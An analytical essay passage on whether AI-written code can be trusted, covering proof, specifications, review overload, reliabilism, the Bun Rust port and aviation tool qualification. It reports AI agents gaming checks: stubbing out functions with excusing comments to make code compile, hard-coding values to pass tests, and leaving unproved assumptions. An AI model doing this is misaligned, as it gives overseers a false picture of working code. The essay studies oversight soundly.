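Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that rejects any program whose postcondition doesn't refer to a separately written specification. Of its verified Rust programs, 11.5% in one collection and 14.8% in another still failed hidden tests. The most likely cause is a specification that misses part of the requirement, though faults in the tests or the translation could account for some of the failures. They give the example of a program meant to find the largest number, with a condition that accepts any result that isn't negative. Returning 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would satisfy that condition.

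One remedy is to test the specification before trusting the proof, by checking that it rejects wrong answers for a few inputs. For the list 5, 3, 7, the first specification of `largest` accepts 2,147,483,647, which shows that it is too weak. Ye and colleagues used a stricter check while preparing their projects. An agent could submit a proof that no program can satisfy a specification, or that the reference code violates it. The check exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

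Such checks find only the mistakes somebody thinks to look for. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on security software that agents wrote and proved in the SPARK language. One encoding routine worked for only one set of parameters, and a procedure for deriving keys had its parts in the wrong order. Both passed every proof because nobody had specified the property each one violated.

Agents can also leave gaps in the proof itself. Verification languages let an author assume a statement without proving it, which is useful in a draft. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) compares several attempts to verify the same linked list in Verus. One agent finished in 10 minutes with 612 lines of code and 46 assumptions. Another took 50 minutes and wrote 2,259 lines with no assumptions, but its prompt had asked for a full demonstration. Assumptions are easy to count, so reviewers should count them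 before accepting a verified program.

Finally, every proof relies on some software that nobody has proved correct. SampCert adds random noise to statistics to protect people's privacy, and Amazon uses it in one of its services. According to Lean (2026), SampCert's proof is more than 12,000 lines long, but users still have to trust the tool that turns the proved code into the code that runs.

### Two objections to program proof

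Philosophers and computer scientists questioned the value of proving programs correct long before models could write proofs. In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. Colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result in their own work, and they find errors along the way. Proofs about programs are long and dull, so nobody will do this for them. They thought a machine that printed "VERIFIED" would not help much, because the programmer still wouldn't know how far to rely on the program.

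A proof checker largely removes the need to read a proof before trusting it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that in November 2026 a researcher at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, more than anyone could read. The organisation that develops Lean ran its checker on the proof and declared "full confidence" in it. People need to trust only the kernel, the small part of Lean that checks each step.

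The kernel does go through a social process. Many people depend on it, and programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Yang and colleagues found some support for this with Csmith, as they never saw two unrelated compilers make the same mistake on a test program. But they cite an earlier experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs shared many errors.

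Kernels can fail too. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions a bug in summer 2026 that briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, though the site isn't a strong source. If the report is right, it is somewhat reassuring that the error was found quickly, but a disproof of a famous conjecture gets far more scrutiny than a proof about a delivery fee.

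The objection is stronger for specifications. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis expected the specifications of real systems to be long, complicated and constantly changing. No checker can confirm that a specification matches what people want, so people still have to read it, argue about it and try it out. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that companies now building AI systems to verify software face the same difficulty, because somebody has to write down how an application should behave before a model can prove anything about it.

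A proof can stop working even when the code stays the same. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes some memory operations he had proved correct seven years earlier. The newest version of the prover could no longer complete the proof. He estimated that fixing it would take several days of work, and gave the job to an agent. Ochem's company sells such tools, but the example counts against its own product. If agents can do this kind of upkeep reliably, one of the main practical arguments against proof becomes much weaker.

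James Fetzer raised a different objection in 1988, in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. He argued that a proof can be conclusive about a program as an abstract object, just as it can be about numbers, but that a running program is a physical process, whose behavior people can learn only by observing it. So a proof can establish at most that the program will work if the machine behaves as described.

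Machine checking doesn't answer Fetzer's point, because the checker also works on a description of the machine. CompCert had a small problem of this kind on the PowerPC, where its proof was valid for a processor that accepts larger numbers than the real one does. Defenders of verification can accept the point and still value the proof, because engineers can use it to see which assumptions to test. They can also extend proofs from the source code to the machine code and the design of the processor, but at some level they have to rely on observation. Thompson warned that a back door in microcode, the instructions built into a processor, would be almost impossible to detect, and a proof about the software running on that processor would still pass.

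## Whether to trust code whose making nobody can explain

A Lean proof passes or fails whoever wrote it, and so does Wheeler's comparison of two compilers. This suggests a general argument that it doesn't matter whether anyone can explain how a program came about:

1. Code is an artefact, so people can examine it without knowing its origin.
2. A check is equally strong whoever wrote the code.
3. Therefore the origin of the code adds nothing, and only the checks count.

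The argument works well for a small patch such as `x > 20` in the shop's delivery function, which would be just as correct if it had been chosen at random. But the first premise holds only if somebody has time to examine the code, and the second only if the producer hasn't fitted the code to the check.

### More code than people can read

Developers had limited patience for machine-made patches even before coding agents existed. In June 2021, Noller and colleagues surveyed 103 software practitioners about repair tools. While 72% were willing to review such patches, 72% also said they would look at no more than five before losing trust or interest in the tool. Extra test cases would increase trust for 93%. The researchers concluded that full trust requires a person to review the patch. This is a strong conclusion to draw from the answers, since only ten people mentioned manual inspection when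 asked what else would increase their trust. Nine mentioned the tool's reputation, and eight mentioned an explanation of the patch.

The tools of the time rarely produced a patch worth reading. The best of five tools had to be given the line to fix, and with an hour per bug, it found a correct patch among its first ten for 8 of 60 bugs.

By 2026, there were too few people to read the code being written. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it is merged into the project's code. The company reached the target after ten months, when about 90% of pull requests were labeled AI-authored.

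| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that the number of pull requests no person reviewed rose about ninefold. People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before but couldn't keep up with the volume. The typical pull request had also grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

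The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This gives some support to the view that the lost reviews weren't essential. He and colleagues take it as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers have to notice a fault before they reverse a change, and slow damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain, wouldn't show up in this measure. The company was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending, so other firms may see smaller changes.

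Reviews are becoming less thorough elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers merged pull requests from 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed the AI-assisted ones less often, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it probably comes from a few people who submit many pull requests. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of pull request, including those with no sign of AI use.

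*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers who had heavy review loads and a survey of others. Developers described fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Many found AI review tools useful, but those who used them did not report less difficulty keeping up.

So the first premise is true of any single piece of code, but not of all the code together, because people can't examine every pull request. Knowing which ones came from an unreliable source would help them choose which to examine.

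### Tests that the producer has worked against

The second premise holds for a proof, because a valid proof shows that the code meets its specification no matter how many failed attempts came before it. The value of a passing test suite as evidence, however, depends on how often the producer is right and how often its wrong patches pass, as the earlier calculation showed.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that, with enough optimization, a system can overfit to any fixed set of tests. He says that the C compiler built by Anthropic's agents contains hard-coded values that satisfy its test suite but won't work in general. An attacker who could influence a model might also study a project's tests and plant flaws that the tests miss.

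Withholding the tests from the producer helps, but if the producer is usually wrong, some of its wrong patches will still pass by chance. So how the code was made matters to the extent that the checks leave doubt about whether it is correct. People disagree about what should settle that doubt.

### Trusting a reliable process

One answer is that a reliable process is enough to justify trust. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend this view for computer simulations, though they accept that nobody can survey the steps. Under their view, which they call computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives true results most of the time, even if the person can't follow the steps. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a good espresso is a reason to expect another good one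 tomorrow only if it came from a reliable machine, rather than by luck from an unreliable one.

Durán and Formanek do not treat a good track record as enough, since a history of successes and failures is only one of their four sources of reliability. The others are tests of the program against its mathematical model and against the world, agreement between models built in different ways, and expert knowledge. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends this view to machine learning and warns against relying on accuracy alone. He argues that a neural network's high accuracy in separating photographs of convicted or wanted people from photographs of others gave nobody a reason to believe that a person was a criminal because of their face.

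Most programmers trust their compilers without having read the compiler's code, and few use one that has been proved correct. A coding agent could earn similar trust if outsiders tested it, different models produced equivalent patches, and its past patches kept working.

A track record must be long to support much confidence. After 300 correct patches in a row, one can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such patches are wrong. The same confidence that fewer than one in a million are wrong requires about three million correct patches in a row. These estimates also apply only if the new patches resemble the old ones, and they may not, because companies replace their models every few months.

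Somebody must also have judged the old patches properly. GenProg's record looked far better before Qi and colleagues checked it. Durán and Formanek anticipate this difficulty by requiring that the sources of reliability be reliable themselves, though they admit they can't say where the chain of sources ends.

### Requiring a proof

Advocates of proof want a guarantee that doesn't depend on the track record of whoever or whatever wrote the code. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. He thinks people could then stop reading AI-generated code, just as they don't read the machine code a compiler generates. Such proofs used to take too much work to be practical. By 2009, proving the seL4 operating-system kernel correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. Kleppmann expects AI models to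 greatly reduce that work.

De Moura adds that the company that supplies the AI should not also supply the verifier, because it would have a conflict of interest. He also has an interest, since he recommends Lean for the job. His best example is zlib, a widely used compression library. An agent translated it into Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data gives back the original at every compression level, for any data smaller than a gigabyte, which is more inputs than any test suite could try.

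But a program whose compression and decompression both returned data unchanged would also satisfy that theorem. The Lean version had also passed zlib's own tests, which should rule this out. So even here, part of the assurance came from testing, and de Moura calls testing and proof complementary.

Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty moves to the specification. This weakens his comparison with compilers, because each new program needs its own specification. Proof is most useful when the specification is much simpler than the code, as with compression or cryptography. A specification of the delivery function would be about as long as the function, so anyone able to judge the specification could also judge the code.

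### Keeping someone who understands the code

A program can be correct today and still cause trouble next year, when the shop changes its delivery rules and nobody knows how to change the code. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that because programs have to change, the main aim of programming is for programmers to build a theory of how the program solves the problem at hand, rather than to produce programs. Barn and Clark explain that he took this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person who has a theory in this sense can do certain things and also explain them, justify them and answer questions about them.

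Naur considered documentation secondary and thought later programmers could not recover a program's theory from documents alone. In his view, a program dies when the people who hold its theory are gone. It may still run and give useful results, but nobody can respond intelligently to a request for changes.

Some maintainers now impose a similar requirement. LLVM's *AI Tool Use Policy* lets contributors to the compiler project use any tool, but they must read all generated code before asking others to review it. They are fully accountable for the code and should be able to answer questions about it. The policy advises newcomers to start with small contributions they can fully understand.

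This position doesn't require anyone to know how the code was made. A maintainer could build a theory of GenProg's `exit(0)` patch by reading it, even though the patch came from a random draw. A proof is not enough, though, as STOKE's multiplication routine showed.

If agents also make the later changes, people may not need the theory for changes that somebody can specify and check completely. But a request such as "make delivery cheaper for regular customers" leaves a lot open, and whoever carries it out has to know how the program relates to the shop's business. Naur was probably too strict about documents, since people do learn old programs by reading and running them, but this takes time, and more of it as the unread code piles up.

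### Overseeing the process: the Bun port

When there is too much code to read, people can oversee the process that produces it instead. A clear recent example is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has over 22 million downloads a month. Bun was written in Zig, which requires programmers to manage memory by hand, and their mistakes kept causing crashes and memory leaks. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes having Claude translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. The work took 11 days in May 2026, with one engineer supervising up to 64 instances of Claude at a time. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so his account isn't neutral.

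The port added about a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, which would be quick for careful review, reading them would take one person about a year of full-time work. Sumner read a lot of the code, but mostly he relied on a procedure:

1. One instance of the model translated a file, following written rules on how to express Zig patterns in Rust.
2. Two other instances reviewed the change. They saw only the diff, and their instructions were to assume that it was wrong.
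3. Another instance applied the corrections.
4. Once all the files existed, similar loops fixed compiler errors and then failing tests, until the whole test suite passed on six platforms.

When something went wrong, Sumner's policy was "fixing the process that generates the code instead of hand-fixing the code". For example, when he asked for code that compiled, the model began replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins and writing long comments to excuse its workarounds. He told the reviewing instances to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours. The main advantage of this approach is that one new instruction can prevent a mistake in hundreds of files. But an agent could satisfy Sumner's rule by leaving out the comment and keeping the workaround, so the tests were needed as a separate check.

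The port passed tests that make over a million checks on some platforms, and Sumner reports that his team neither skipped nor deleted any tests. By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, things that had worked before the port and no longer did. The team has fixed all of them. In one, the Zig code called a necessary function inside an assertion. Zig runs such a call in every build, but the Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler leaves out of released builds, so the function no longer ran there. In another, the model had written 64 where the original used a much larger number, and its comment called the value a placeholder, so anyone who read that line would have had good reason to question it.

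Nineteen known regressions is a good result for such a large change. Anthropic has shipped the port inside Claude Code since June, and Sumner writes that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) found signs of the port in his own copy.

But translation suits this method unusually well. The old program defined what the new one should do, and the tests existed before the work began. Sumner also kept the translation close to the original, so that anyone who understood the Zig code could understand the Rust code. In Naur's terms, the team kept its theory of the program. If agents wrote a program of the same size from scratch, its maintainers would start with no theory of it, and the agents might have written the tests as well.

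### Human programmers are opaque too

Defenders of machine-made code often reply that nobody can observe a programmer's thinking either, yet companies trust programmers. This reply is sound for judging a single patch, as the programmer's hunch about the delivery function showed, but the comparison is weaker in three other respects.

**Accountability.** Programmers who submit careless work can lose their colleagues' trust or their job, so they have a reason to be careful with code that no test covers. A model faces no comparable consequences. LLVM deals with this by treating the human contributor as the author, but that works only if the contributor understands the code. Reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reported that communication changed most when AI-authored submissions seemed to have nobody answerable for them or just repeated a tool's output.

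A second reviewer helps less if it tends to miss the same mistakes as the first. If each reviewer misses one mistake in ten, 1% of mistakes get past both when their errors are independent, but 10% do when their blind spots are identical. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that people's errors aren't fully independent, but two instances of one model have the same weights, so they are probably closer to the 10% case. Giving them different instructions can help. In the Bun port, reviewing instances caught serious memory errors that another instance had just written. A popular model can also repeat the same mistake in thousands of projects, while a programmer's bad habit mostly stays in the code that person works on.

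A programmer who is asked about their code can often say what they were trying to do and which alternatives they rejected. But people also invent reasons afterwards, and a model can give a clear, testable account of what its code does, so this difference is smaller than it first seems. A larger difference is that a colleague who has been there for several years knows things about the organization that nobody wrote down, while an agent has only its training and its context. Once that colleague leaves, the people maintaining human-written code are no better off than those maintaining an agent's code.

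### When aviation rules accept a check of the output

Aviation regulators have had to decide when engineers may rely on a tool. DO-178C, the main standard for airliner software, grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. Developers must qualify a tool, which means producing evidence that it works dependably, if the tool eliminates, reduces or automates a step the standard requires and nobody verifies its output in the way the standard prescribes.

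How much evidence developers need depends on the harm that the tool could do. There are five qualification levels, and level 1 is the strictest. For level A software, the rules work like this:

| What the tool could do | Example | Qualification level |
|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the aircraft's software | A code generator whose output nobody reviews | 1 |
| Miss an error, when developers also use its result to skip other steps | A prover that checks for overflow, if developers then drop some of their tests | 4 |
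| Miss an error, with no other steps skipped | A program that runs tests and compares the results | 5 |

A compiler could put errors into the aircraft's software, but developers don't usually qualify it because they test the compiled program against its requirements. At level A, they must also examine any machine code the compiler added that doesn't correspond directly to the source.

By the same reasoning, a coding agent would need no qualification if developers verified everything it wrote. This is very close to the argument that only the checks count, but the checks are demanding. Developers must compare the source code with the requirements and trace each part of it to a requirement. They must also derive the tests from the requirements, not the code, and measure which parts of the code the tests ran. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must do much of this work. An agent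 can't satisfy these checks just by adjusting its code until a known set of tests passes.

A developer who wanted to skip the code review because the agent had proved reliable would have to qualify the agent itself. For level A software, that means developing the agent about as rigorously as the aircraft's own software, including tracing its code to requirements. It is hard to see how anyone could do that for billions of weights that no designer chose. Qualifying a small proof checker would be much more realistic.

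The same rule applies to AI reviewers. AI reviews partly replaced human ones at the company that He and colleagues studied. On an aircraft project, an AI review could replace a required human review only if the developer had qualified the tool or somebody verified its findings.
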